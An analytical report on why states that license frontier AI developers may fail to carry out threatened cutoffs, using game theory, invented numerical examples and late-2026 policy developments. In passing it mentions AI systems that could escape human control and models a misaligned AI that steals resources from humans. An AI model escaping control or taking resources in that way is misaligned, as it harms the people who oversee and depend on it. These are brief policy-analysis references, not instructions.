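# The enforcer's dilemma in punishing a licensed AI developer

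## What the dilemma is and when it arises

The enforcer's dilemma arises when someone has promised to punish a breach of the rules but will lose by doing so. Several governments would face it if they licensed developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) under common rules and agreed to stop dealing with any developer that broke those rules.

Suppose a group of states has signed such an agreement, and it forbids developers to release a new model before outside testers have examined it. A company gets permission to sell in all the member states and obeys the rules for three years. Then a rival gets ahead, and the company releases its next model untested. Nobody disputes the facts. The agreement prescribes exclusion from every member's market, but by now hospitals in those countries use the company's models to schedule operations, and tax offices use them to process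 returns. The government of the company's home country hints that it will respond to an exclusion by imposing tariffs and no longer passing on warnings of cyberattacks. Each member promises to act once another has. A year later the company is still selling, and its competitors have concluded that the testing rule will not be enforced.

In this report, the developer's permission is a *licence*, and the developer that holds it is a *licensee*. The *host state* is the licensee's home country, which may back the licensee. An *enforcing state* is one that has promised to impose a *cutoff* on a licensee that breaks the rules, which means withdrawing the licence and banning purchases from the developer and other dealings with it. An enforcing state's *dependence* is what it would lose if the developer's products disappeared, after counting whatever substitutes it could find. European AI Forum's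 *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) suggests that dependence has been a sensitive subject in Europe since the US government blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

Proposals for domestic law give the clearest idea of what a licence might contain. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier system into three stages (assembling the hardware, training the model, deploying it) and argues that a regulator could attach requirements to each. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. The conditions could include protecting the model against theft, evaluating it during training and before release, and monitoring it after release. Smith was writing about the United States, where courts and police can enforce the withdrawal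 of a licence. In a regime shared by several states, the licensee's staff and computers may be within the jurisdiction of only one member, and the others can do little more than refuse to trade.

### Reasoning back from the last move

A *credible threat* is one that its maker would still want to carry out when the time came. Game theorists check for this by *backward induction*, working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the beginning. In the licensing story, the states first announce the cutoff, then the licensee obeys or breaks the rule, and finally the enforcing states either carry out the cutoff or let the violation pass.

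The enforcer's dilemma arises when a licensed AI developer doubts a state's threat to cut it off and skips required tests. The state may then have to choose between a punishment that harms the state itself and an embarrassing retreat. Once the untested model is on sale, the state compares what it would lose by a cutoff with what it would gain. If the loss is larger, it lets the violation pass. The developer can predict this, so it skips the tests if it gains anything by doing so, and announcing the penalty at signing changes nobody's behaviour. If the gain from a cutoff is larger than the loss, the developer expects the penalty and obeys, and the state never has to impose it.

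According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper to that year's economics prize, this way of solving a game comes close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1965. In such an equilibrium, everyone's expectations match what everyone would do later, whatever anyone chooses today, so an announcement isn't credible if the announcer would not carry it out when the time came.

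Sensible governments make such announcements because of *time inconsistency*, which means that a plan that is best when a government announces it can stop being best when the government must carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic treatment, gives the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and rational people would not live there if they knew the government would never build dams and levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the expense. People foresee this and build, and the government then protects the houses, even if it sincerely said beforehand that it would not.

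The algebra behind the example is short. Let *x* be the number of houses, *π* the amount that the government later spends on levees, and *S* the welfare of society, which depends on both. The number of houses depends in turn on the spending that people expect, so *x* = *X*(*π*). (Kydland and Prescott also carry along a first-period policy and the householders' later decisions, which do not affect the point.) A government that chooses *π* after the houses are up takes *x* as fixed, and it settles where

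∂S/∂π = 0,

that is, where a little more spending would no longer raise welfare. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of its spending on building, and it would settle where

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dX/dπ) = 0.

The two answers are the same only if levees don't affect building or building doesn't affect welfare. In licensing, breaches of the rules correspond to houses, and the enforcing states' leniency corresponds to levees. The extra term is then deterrence, which matters a great deal on the day of signing but drops out of a government's calculation once a breach has happened.

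Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if in each period it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later governments will choose in the same way. The term can mislead, because a government that builds the levees after swearing not to is consistent in this sense. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", they write, and the policymaker may weigh the whole future correctly. The problem arises because nothing makes future officials care how their choices, once people foresee them, affect behaviour today. Householders don't need perfect foresight to spoil the plan. They need only some idea of how officials will respond, which a licensee would have from reading the trade statistics.

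The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that time inconsistency arises even when a government and its citizens share the same goals, as they do in the flood plain, and even without an unforeseen shock. The licensing case is harder on both counts. The licensee and the host state want the enforcing states to give way and can put pressure on them. Dependence on the product also tends to grow in the years between signing and breach, as users build their work around it, so a cutoff that would have been a nuisance at the start becomes a serious loss.

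Kydland and Prescott mention an obvious solution to the flood plain problem, a law against building there. Such a law works inside a country because someone will stop the builders. The licensing agreement is already a law of this kind, but the states that must enforce it would rather not. Still, governments do sometimes stick to a plan that no longer suits them, as with patents, Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy would be to let everybody copy it, yet few people would seriously propose this, because the prospect of a patent is part of what induces people to invent. So the right institutions can keep governments to a plan despite time inconsistency.

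The argument is also limited because backward induction needs a last move to start from, and Kydland and Prescott point out that it cannot be applied where there is no final period. A licensing regime has no fixed end, and other licensees watch how the states treat the first offender. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a popular retelling of the flood story, centers on the government's record. The public has seen the government bail out flood victims before, so it discounts the promise that there will be no bailout this time. An enforcing state that expects to lose something later because others saw it back down has an extra reason to act now, though how strong that reason is remains a separate question.

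### Two halves of one dilemma

The first half of the dilemma is that punishment harms the enforcing state. A state that cuts off a developer loses access to its products, and may also lose trade with the host state and that state's help in other matters. These losses begin immediately and fall on identifiable parties, such as a hospital that must replace its software or an exporter that faces a new tariff.

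The second half of the dilemma is that every country shares the benefits of punishment. If a cutoff persuades other licensees to test their models, people everywhere are safer, including in countries that kept buying. Each state would therefore like to *free-ride*, that is, to benefit while leaving the punishing to another state.

A state may refuse to impose a cutoff even when the members as a group would gain more than they lost, because the state bears the loss itself while the benefit is shared. If the cutoff did the state no harm, it would hardly matter that others gained too. If the state received the whole benefit, it could weigh that against even a large loss and would sometimes decide to go ahead.

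The dilemma does not arise for a state with a good substitute, because it loses little by a cutoff. It also does not arise for a state whose own networks are under attack from the licensee's model. That state will want the product gone whatever its neighbours do, and needs no promise to make it act. The dilemma is sharpest when the breach creates a real but diffuse risk and the enforcing state uses the product every day. A skipped test is such a breach, because the model may well turn out to be harmless, and the state would then have given up the product only to uphold the rule.

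### Where licensing stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international licensing regime for frontier AI exists, so no state has had to decide whether to carry out such a cutoff. There are proposals, one joint appeal and some diplomacy.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to the situation described above. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving each state's own regulator to deal with the firms in its territory. One reason for this arrangement is that countries with leading laboratories would not want international inspectors inside those laboratories, for fear of losing secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. The scheme is modelled on existing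 bodies for aviation, shipping and the policing of illicit finance. It excludes military AI, and a small group of states could start it and admit others later.

The clause most relevant to the dilemma is optional. After some lead time, it would require a state to write the trade ban into its own law to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual collective-action problem, because states would have to coordinate to avoid punishing rather than to punish.

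The argument works well against drift, because the ban stays in force if a government does nothing. It is weaker against a deliberate decision to give way. A parliament that passed the ban can suspend it, and the other members must then decide whether to decertify a trading partner that has only been lenient. Decertifying would harm them too, so backward induction applies to that decision as it did to the original cutoff. Certifying states also makes the penalty bigger. A ban on one country's AI covers every developer there and the goods that contain their systems, so it costs the importing states far more than cutting off a single licensee would. The counter-argument is that a host state with its whole industry at stake has every reason to discipline the offender itself, in which case the ban may never be used.

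Political support for steps in this direction grew in the autumn of 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a joint call published on 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, common standards, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Penalties do not appear in the summary. Many possible enforcing states signed, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States and China, the two likeliest host states, did not sign, nor did the UK, France, Japan or India.

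The United States and China have their own arrangement. After a September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents. The dialogue carries no penalties. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

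When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. In Shenzhen, Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A government with that view would probably side with its developers against a foreign cutoff. But it is willing to restrict trade itself. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is close to the use of export controls that Trager and colleagues had in mind, but Washington is using them to keep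 a rival behind and has not tied them to any shared safety rule.

In the newest initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a compact on AI with independent verification among its principles, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and the target is the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* adds that Britain's AI Security Institute should publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AI companies drew up a separate set of principles, which King Charles launched on 4 December, but these do not aim to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles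 leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Few people know what form Burnham's compact will take, and it will need American and Chinese assent, according to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure in the analysis speaks of something close to a coalition of the willing. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a compact that allowed their own developers to be cut off. If a coalition went ahead without them, its members would buy their AI from companies whose host states had never agreed to the rules they were enforcing.

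## Working out whether one state will carry out its threat

*The rational enforcement of international law*, by the political scientist Alexander Thompson (2009), uses a small game to model the choice an enforcing state faces after a breach. The game includes other governments because their objections can make punishment more burdensome for the enforcer. Thompson was replying to the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who argued that states obey international law chiefly to protect their reputations, since the burden of punishing a violator is often so great that the threat isn't credible. Thompson calls this credibility problem the *sanctioners' dilemma* and thinks Guzman dismissed punishment too quickly.

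### Thompson's game

The players are a potential violator, an enforcing state and a third state that represents the rest of the international community. Thompson's violator is a state, but the reasoning is the same if the violator is a licensee. If the host state retaliates on the licensee's behalf, the damage counts as part of the harm that the cutoff does to the enforcing state.

The violator moves first. If it obeys, it loses *c* and the other two get zero, which is Thompson's baseline for normal cooperation. If it breaks the rules and the enforcing state ignores the breach, the violator gets zero because it has avoided losing *c*, while the enforcing state loses *v* and the third state loses *w*. If the enforcing state imposes a sanction, the violator loses *s* and the enforcing state loses *m*, the material loss from imposing it.

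The third state then supports the sanction or opposes it. If it supports the sanction, it loses *u*, the political damage from backing an action that others may consider unlawful or one-sided. If it opposes the sanction, it loses *z*, the damage that an annoyed enforcing state can do to it through trade, aid or military help. Opposition also makes the enforcing state lose *p*, a political loss on top of *m*.

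| Outcome | Violator | Enforcing state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violator obeys | −*c* | 0 | 0 |
| It breaks the rules and the enforcing state ignores the breach | 0 | −*v* | −*w* |
| The enforcing state imposes a sanction with the third state's support | −*s* | −*m* | −*u* |
| The enforcing state imposes a sanction against the third state's opposition | −*s* | −*m* − *p* | −*z* |

Everyone knows all the payoffs and sees every earlier move, so backward induction solves the game. The third state supports the sanction if *u* is smaller than *z*. The enforcing state can work this out in advance, and what it does depends on the size of *v*:

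- If *v* is smaller than *m*, it never imposes the sanction. Foreign support makes no difference, because support only removes *p*.
- If *v* is larger than *m* + *p*, it always imposes the sanction, even if others object.
- If *v* lies between *m* and *m* + *p*, it imposes the sanction only if it expects support.

The violator, finally, obeys if it expects a sanction and *s* is larger than *c*.

The enforcing state can sometimes bargain for the support it needs. Suppose *u* is larger than *z*, so that the third state would rather oppose. Switching to support would make the third state worse off by *u* − *z* and save the enforcing state *p*. If *p* is larger than *u* − *z*, a bargain is possible, which Thompson describes as a promise by the enforcing state to limit its retaliation if the third state supports it. Such a bargain helps only a state whose *v* is already larger than *m*.

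Third states may oppose a justified sanction because they can't tell why the enforcing state is imposing it. A government that bans a foreign AI developer while its own companies sell a competing model will look protectionist, regardless of the test results. Thompson considers this the worst case and expects it to be less common where an international institution has confirmed the breach.

Thompson's game assumes that a sanction ends the harm completely, since the enforcing state's payoff after a sanction includes its costs but no *v*. This assumption matters a good deal for AI. If a cutoff removed only part of the harm, the state would have to compare that part with *m*.

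In the solution, nobody ever imposes a sanction, and Thompson attributes the sanctions that do occur to uncertainty and miscalculation. He adds that people who judge sanctions by the cases they can see will underrate them, because threats that work never lead to a sanction.

### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a licensee can save itself trouble by releasing a model without the required tests. All figures are in points per year of cutoff. An unpunished violation would harm the enforcing state by 8 points. A cutoff would harm that state by 5 points when it signs the agreement and by 12 points three years later, because by then its hospitals and tax offices rely on the product. The licensee would lose 20 points from a full cutoff and 6 points from obeying the rules.

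The state's threat is credible when the license is signed. The state would lose 8 points by ignoring a breach and 5 by imposing a cutoff, or 7 if opposition from other governments added a political loss of 2. It would therefore impose the cutoff whatever other governments did. The licensee would lose 6 points by running its tests and 20 from a cutoff, so it runs them.

Three years later, the state still loses 8 points if it ignores a breach, but it loses 12 if it imposes a cutoff. Carrying out its threat would leave it 4 points worse off, even if every other government approved. The licensee can see this, so it skips the tests and saves 6 points.

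If the cost rises evenly from 5 to 12 over the three years, it reaches 6 after about five months. A cutoff that other governments oppose then costs as much as the breach (6 + 2 = 8), and from then on the state will act only with support. After about fifteen months the material cost alone reaches 8, and no amount of support is enough. Diplomacy could therefore make the difference for only about ten months. Lining up allies later in the second year, after the state's hospitals had rebuilt their schedules around the product, would not lead it to carry out the threat.

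The figure of 8 stands for harm that the cutoff would stop. Suppose half of the harm came from criminals abroad who use the untested model to attack the state's networks. They could keep using it after the state stopped buying, so a cutoff would spare the state only 4 points of harm. That is less than the 5 points the state would lose by cutting off purchases at signing, so the threat would be empty from the start.

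The harm could also be larger because, as Thompson points out, some domestic groups press their governments to punish foreign violators. In licensing, these would most likely be rival developers that paid for their own tests and are losing customers to a company that didn't. If ignoring them added 5 points of harm, the total would be 13, and even the year-three threat would be credible as long as other governments didn't object. Thompson also expects a state to gain some standing by punishing a violator, which is another reason to act.

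### When the licensee can only guess

A real licensee doesn't know exactly how much a cutoff would cost a government. Suppose it puts the chance of a cutoff at *q*. Breaking the rules then costs it 20*q* on average, and obeying costs 6 for certain. A licensee that cares only about the average obeys if

20*q* ≥ 6, that is, *q* ≥ 6/20 = 30%.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models how a coalition's voting rules affect deterrence, and it contains the same result in slightly different form. In the model, the attacker attacks if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain if nobody responds and C is its loss if somebody does. For the licensee, B is the 6 it gains by skipping the tests, and C is 20 − 6 = 14, how much worse off it is after a cutoff than if it had obeyed. The threshold is 6/(6 + 14), which is again 30%.

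So the states don't need to convince the licensee that a cutoff is certain, or even likely. An empty threat can work if the licensee isn't sure it's empty. Suppose that in year three the licensee knows only that the cost of a cutoff is between 5 and 12, with every value equally likely. The state would act if the cost were below 8, so the licensee puts the chance of a cutoff at 3/7, or about 43%. That is enough to make it obey, even though the true cost is 12 and the state would have backed down.

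Relying on this would be unwise, because a developer can see which ministries and hospitals use its product, how often, and for what, and may know more about a country's dependence than the country's government does. The threshold also rises when the developer loses more by obeying. If a rival gets ahead and the developer loses 12 points from a delay for testing instead of 6, it will obey only if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is at least 60%.

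Past sanctions give a rough idea of how often states carry out their threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) catalogues 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed economic sanctions. They imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and went no further than a threat in the other 567. On the face of it, a licensee that expected governments to behave as they have in the past would put the chance of a cutoff at 60%, twice what is needed to make it obey.

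The 60% is too low in one respect, because it includes cases in which the target gave way to the threat and the sender had no reason to go on. Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes, including negotiated settlements, and 262 of these came before any sanction. Excluding those 262, senders imposed sanctions in nearly three-quarters of all the other cases.

In other respects the rate is much too high. A case enters the data only when a government makes a threat or imposes a sanction, so breaches that governments let pass without doing either are missing. The United States was the main sender in a little over 48% of cases, and it can bear the cost of a trade dispute better than most countries. Nearly half of the cases were purely trade disputes, in which a tariff may please the sender's own producers. A medium-sized country giving up software that its hospitals use every day is in a very different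 position, and the rate for such countries is probably a good deal lower. Morgan and colleagues also recorded whether the expected cost to the sender was minor, major or severe, so the data would allow a better estimate. The rate among the severe cases should be compared with the 30%.

### Why a threat that sounded firm turns out to be empty

A government may let a breach pass for at least three different reasons, and they call for different remedies. Observers tend to say that it lost its nerve.

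A threat may never have been credible to anyone who thought ahead. Suppose the state would have lost 12 points by cutting off the licensee at any time since signing. The breach's harm of 8 would have been too small to justify a cutoff, and the licensee could have worked this out before signing. A threat can also be credible now but not for a breach some years away. If everyone can foresee that the state's loss from a cutoff will reach 12 in year three, the threat made at signing is credible against a breach next month but not against one in year three. A patient licensee will obey the rules while its customers come to depend on it, and break them afterwards.

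Another explanation is that the threat was credible at first, but the cost of a cutoff then grew unexpectedly. The government meant what it said when it signed the agreement and the cost was 5. It backs down because the cost has since risen above 8. The remedy is to keep the cost below 8, or at least to keep measuring it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds something similar in an imagined pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers. Each side monitors the other and restarts its own development if it catches the other cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time. With illustrative numbers, the lagging country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months at month 24. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after month 18.9 it takes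 more than the two sides are willing to pay for, so the agreement is no longer sustainable. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it sustainable until month 31.8. The mechanism differs in the licensing case, where the state has plenty of time to respond but responding becomes more and more expensive. In both cases, a commitment that was sound when made can stop being sound even if nobody breaks it.

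The remaining explanation is time inconsistency in the strict sense, which can arise even when the costs stay the same. Suppose that, from signing through breach, a cutoff costs the state 12 points and a breach does 8 points of harm. On the day of signing, the state would gladly bind itself to a cutoff if it could, because the licensee would then obey and the state would lose nothing instead of 8. Once a breach has happened, a cutoff costs 12 and saves 8, so the state would rather not impose it. Being bound was useful because it would have prevented the breach, and it is now too late for that, as it was in the flood plain case.

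A time-inconsistent threat is easy to mistake for a simple bluff, because neither convinces a licensee who thinks ahead. The difference is that a state making a time-inconsistent threat would have wanted to bind itself to carrying it out. Even a licensee that fears a cutoff may break the rules by accident, and a state that had bound itself would then have to impose the cutoff. If the chance of such an accident is *e*, a bound state loses 12*e* points on average, whereas an unbound state loses 8, because the licensee will certainly break the rules. Binding is better as long as *e* is below two-thirds, which it surely is. But if the breach would do only 1 point of harm, binding is better only if *e* is below 1/12, or about 8%. A government that threatens a careless developer with a full cutoff over a trivial breach probably wouldn't want to be bound to that threat, which would make it a bluff.

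A cutoff keeps some of its benefit after a breach because it can still stop harm that would otherwise continue. The 8 points measure this remaining benefit. If an untested model is still in service, for example, every further day carries some risk, and a cutoff ends that risk for the state that imposes it. People who say that a rational government never punishes, because punishment can't undo the breach, overlook this benefit. Had the cost stayed at 5, it alone would have been enough to make the state act, even if the state had no interest in deterring anyone.

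How much harm remains to be stopped depends on the kind of breach. If the licensee let thieves copy its model, a cutoff won't recover the copies. If it released a model without testing it, then ran the tests a month later and passed them, the danger is over. A cutoff would then save the state nothing, so even a cost of 5 would be too much. A licensee that understood this would release early, test late, and present the results when the enforcing state objected. Punishing it would still support the rule, and perhaps the state's reputation for enforcing it, but would not protect anyone from that model.

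### Whether fear of AI makes enforcement easy

Some writers on advanced AI doubt that this arithmetic matters much. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) considers how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. One danger is a lack of credible deterrence, because leaders may be unwilling to commit to harsh measures, which in extreme cases could include military force. But he thinks leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to follow through.

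In Thompson's terms, Barnett infers a large *v* from what a government has already given up. A country that has sacrificed a great deal by holding back its own companies must believe that the danger is worse than the sacrifice. The inference is sensible, and it would be strong if enforcement required about as much sacrifice as restraint did.

But many enforcing states would have no frontier developer of their own to restrain. They would give up little by signing a licensing agreement, so their signatures would reveal little about how worried they are. A signature also shows only that the harm looked larger than the cost at the time, and in the example the cost more than doubled afterwards. Barnett himself says that the most visible downsides of restraint will grow as economies, armies and daily life come to rely on AI, although he expects the risks of carrying on to outweigh them.

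He also has in mind a regime like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which states ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Enforcement targets anyone found working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Barnett wants people to be able to go on using existing models, partly to reduce the burden of restraint. A state in his regime could stop a forbidden training run without taking software away from its own hospitals, whereas a cutoff under a licence does take it away, which accounts for most of the 12 points.

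Not everyone who studies such agreements shares Barnett's confidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit on training signed by the NATO countries and China, on the pessimistic assumption that they can't shut down one another's development. Finke expects only minor material pressures to bind the great powers, and thinks they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In Gan's model governments do respond to cheating, but only because Gan assumes that recovering a lost position is worth the cost and the risk. That assumption seems fair when a breach could shift the balance of power, but it would need an argument when the breach is a skipped test.

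Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further than Barnett and suggest that a treaty on superintelligence would hardly need enforcing. They regard a race to build it as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back unless it expects the other to race. In their table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A race could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or destroy democracy in the winning country, so a government that understood this would not want to cheat on a partner that was keeping its word. Once leaders share this understanding, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

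Barnett's point was about the enforcing state's willingness to punish, whereas Katzke and Futerman's is about the violator's wish to cheat. In terms of the game, Katzke and Futerman claim that *c* is zero or less, because a well-informed state would rather obey even without a threat. If so, the sanction's credibility hardly matters. For a licensee, *c* is 6, because the company gains from releasing a product some weeks early and most of the risk falls on other people. It would still be tempted even if it understood the danger perfectly well.

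Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and AI will spread through the whole economy. They hope superintelligence is an exception, because a project to build it would be hard to hide and no part of the economy would depend on it while it was unfinished. A licensed product that hospitals and tax offices use every day is nearly the opposite case, because they depend on it.

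Both arguments work for very large breaches. If a licensee secretly trained a system that could escape human control, the harm might be 100 points instead of 8, and an enforcing state would act even if it lost 12 points by doing so and 2 more from foreign opposition. In the example, the state will impose a cutoff in year three for any breach that does more than 14 points of harm a year, if the cutoff would stop the harm. Neither argument covers a missed test by a useful developer, which does only 8 points of harm.

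A government that ignores such a breach may be acting rationally. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) solves a simpler version of the 2009 game, without a third state, in which the violator is a misaligned AI that can either buy zinc from humans or steal it. The humans punish theft only if the harm exceeds the cost of punishing. He concludes that the best amount of harm to tolerate may be more than zero, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

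A licensee can make the same calculation as a government and keep its breach slightly too small to be worth punishing. If other governments would support a cutoff, that limit is 5 points of harm at signing and rises to 12 three years later, as the licensee's customers come to depend on it. The licensee can also divide a large breach into small ones. A state that considered each breach separately would let three breaches of 5 points pass, although together they do 15 points of harm and a single cutoff, which would do at most 14, would stop them all.

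## What cutting off a supplier costs the government that does it

A licensee that wants to keep its breaches just too small to punish has to know what a cutoff would cost the enforcing state. That cost has four parts. The state gives up the product and makes do with the next best one, and its offices spend time and money on the change. Some of its companies lose trade that the ban disrupts. The host state may also retaliate, or stop cooperating on other matters. The invented example's totals of 5 and 12 points could divide like this:

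| Part of the cost (points per year of cutoff) | At signing | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Using the next best product | 1 | 3 |
| Work of switching | 1 | 5 |
| Trade lost as a side effect | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliation and withdrawn cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 12 |

The division and the totals are both invented, but the pattern is likely. In the first months a ministry uses a new model for odd jobs and can drop it within a week. By the third year it has rebuilt its forms, databases and staff training around the model, and undoing these changes accounts for most of the rise in the total. Trade with the host state depends much less on how many offices use the model.

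### Estimating the four parts

When a government cuts off an AI supplier, it loses the difference between that supplier's product and its replacement. Sales figures can overstate this loss because they compare the product with having no AI at all. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports results from a four-week pilot in which 34 programmers at ten Utah state agencies used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the pilot, 71% of them reported saving at least 20 hours, or about an eighth of their working time. If a rival product saved nine-tenths as much, a programmer who had saved 20 hours with Claude would lose only about half an hour a week by switching. The pilot figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified them.

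How good the replacement is depends on who will supply it. A state that cuts off one American developer could buy a model nearly as good from another. But if the United States responded by holding back its other models too, the state would need a model that no foreign government can withdraw. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best of these trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That lag would matter very little to a hospital that schedules operations, but a lot to an agency that must find the holes in its own networks before attackers with newer models do.

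A state also needs somewhere to run an open-weight model. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* reports that Canada has committed 2 billion dollars to its own AI infrastructure, but that American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, operate key facilities. It also reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2025 and European ones produced three. A government should therefore estimate its dependence twice, once assuming that other American models are available and once assuming that they are not.

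The work of switching is harder to see from outside. According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, users inside the US Defense Department thought that replacing Claude could take up to a year and a half. They expected purchasing to be the easy part, with most of the time spent retraining tools, rebuilding the connections between Claude and other software, and rechecking that the resulting systems worked.

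A government needs an inventory to estimate this cost for itself. After the US restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig published a checklist for companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It told them to check not only which staff log in to the model directly, but also which sales platforms, code-management tools and automated agents call it in the background. A company may also depend on a model without knowing it, because some software switches to the latest version automatically or routes requests through another supplier. A ministry could make the same search before a dispute arises and estimate the cost of replacing each item it found.

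Unlike the other parts of the cost, the work of switching comes to an end. The example compares one year of cutoff with one year of harm, but a government may look further ahead. Suppose that the switch takes 18 months and that the cost then falls from 12 points a year to 7. Over *T* years, the cutoff costs

12 × 1.5 + 7 × (*T* − 1.5) = 7*T* + 7.5

points, while the breach would do 8*T* points of harm. The cutoff pays only if *T* is more than seven and a half years, which is longer than most governments last. If the switch took seven months, the cutoff would pay after about three years. Seven months is roughly how long the Pentagon took to stop using Claude in 2026. A state that had practised the change beforehand might therefore be able to make a credible threat where an unprepared one could not, provided that its leaders were willing to wait three years for the benefit.

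The best evidence on lost trade comes from sanctions on whole countries. *Friendly Fire* (2020), by the economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz, studies the sanctions between Russia and 37 countries, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, after Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. It compares actual trade with the trade predicted by a model based on countries' size, the distance between them and other links. The estimated loss was about 4 billion dollars a month, and the countries that imposed sanctions on Russia bore about 45% of it.

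Russia retaliated by banning food imports, but most of the sanctioning countries' loss was in goods that Russia had not banned. French customs records pointed to trouble with trade finance, the credit and guarantees that banks provide to exporters. So a government that estimated its losses from a list of goods the other side might ban would have missed most of them. The 45% doesn't carry over to AI licensing, since a ban on one developer would not frighten banks away from a whole country. But companies outside the dispute may still lose business because somebody they rely on becomes cautious.

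A government that stops its companies from *selling* to a target also harms those companies. Crosignani and colleagues (2024) found that American suppliers lost about 130 billion dollars in stock market value when their Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. An enforcing state would face a loss of this kind if its companies were building data centres for the licensee or selling it electricity, and the cutoff banned that business too.

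Retaliation is the most uncertain of the four costs. A simple estimate multiplies the damage the host state could do by the chance that it would do it. If the host state could inflict 10 points of harm a year and the enforcing state put the chance at one in ten, the expected cost would be 1 point, the same as at signing. If dependence emboldened the host state and raised the chance to one in five, the expected cost would be 2 points. Just Security argues that dependence gives a foreign government leverage even if it never uses it, and that AI offers more leverage than oil did because so few companies control the supply. The article recommends a remedy from the 1973 oil crisis, after which industrial countries agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed, but no such agreement exists for AI.

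### How growing dependence ends credibility

If the cost of cutting off a supplier rises evenly from 5 to 12 points over three years, it passes the breach's 8 points of harm after about 15 months. If it grows by the same percentage every month, it passes 8 after about 19 months and then rises faster than in the even case. If half of the growth comes in the first six months, because a government moved many offices over at once, it passes 8 after about five months. The states that want a product most are likely to adopt it this quickly, so their threats to cut off the supplier would lose credibility soonest.

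Governments can adopt a model very quickly. Business Today reports Anthropic's claims that around 500 federal, state and local government organisations in the United States use Claude, that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February 2026, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Dependence almost certainly grew more slowly than usage, because many new users are only trying the product and the most valuable uses tend to come early. A better measure of dependence would be the number of processes that would stop if the model disappeared overnight, but few governments seem to count these.

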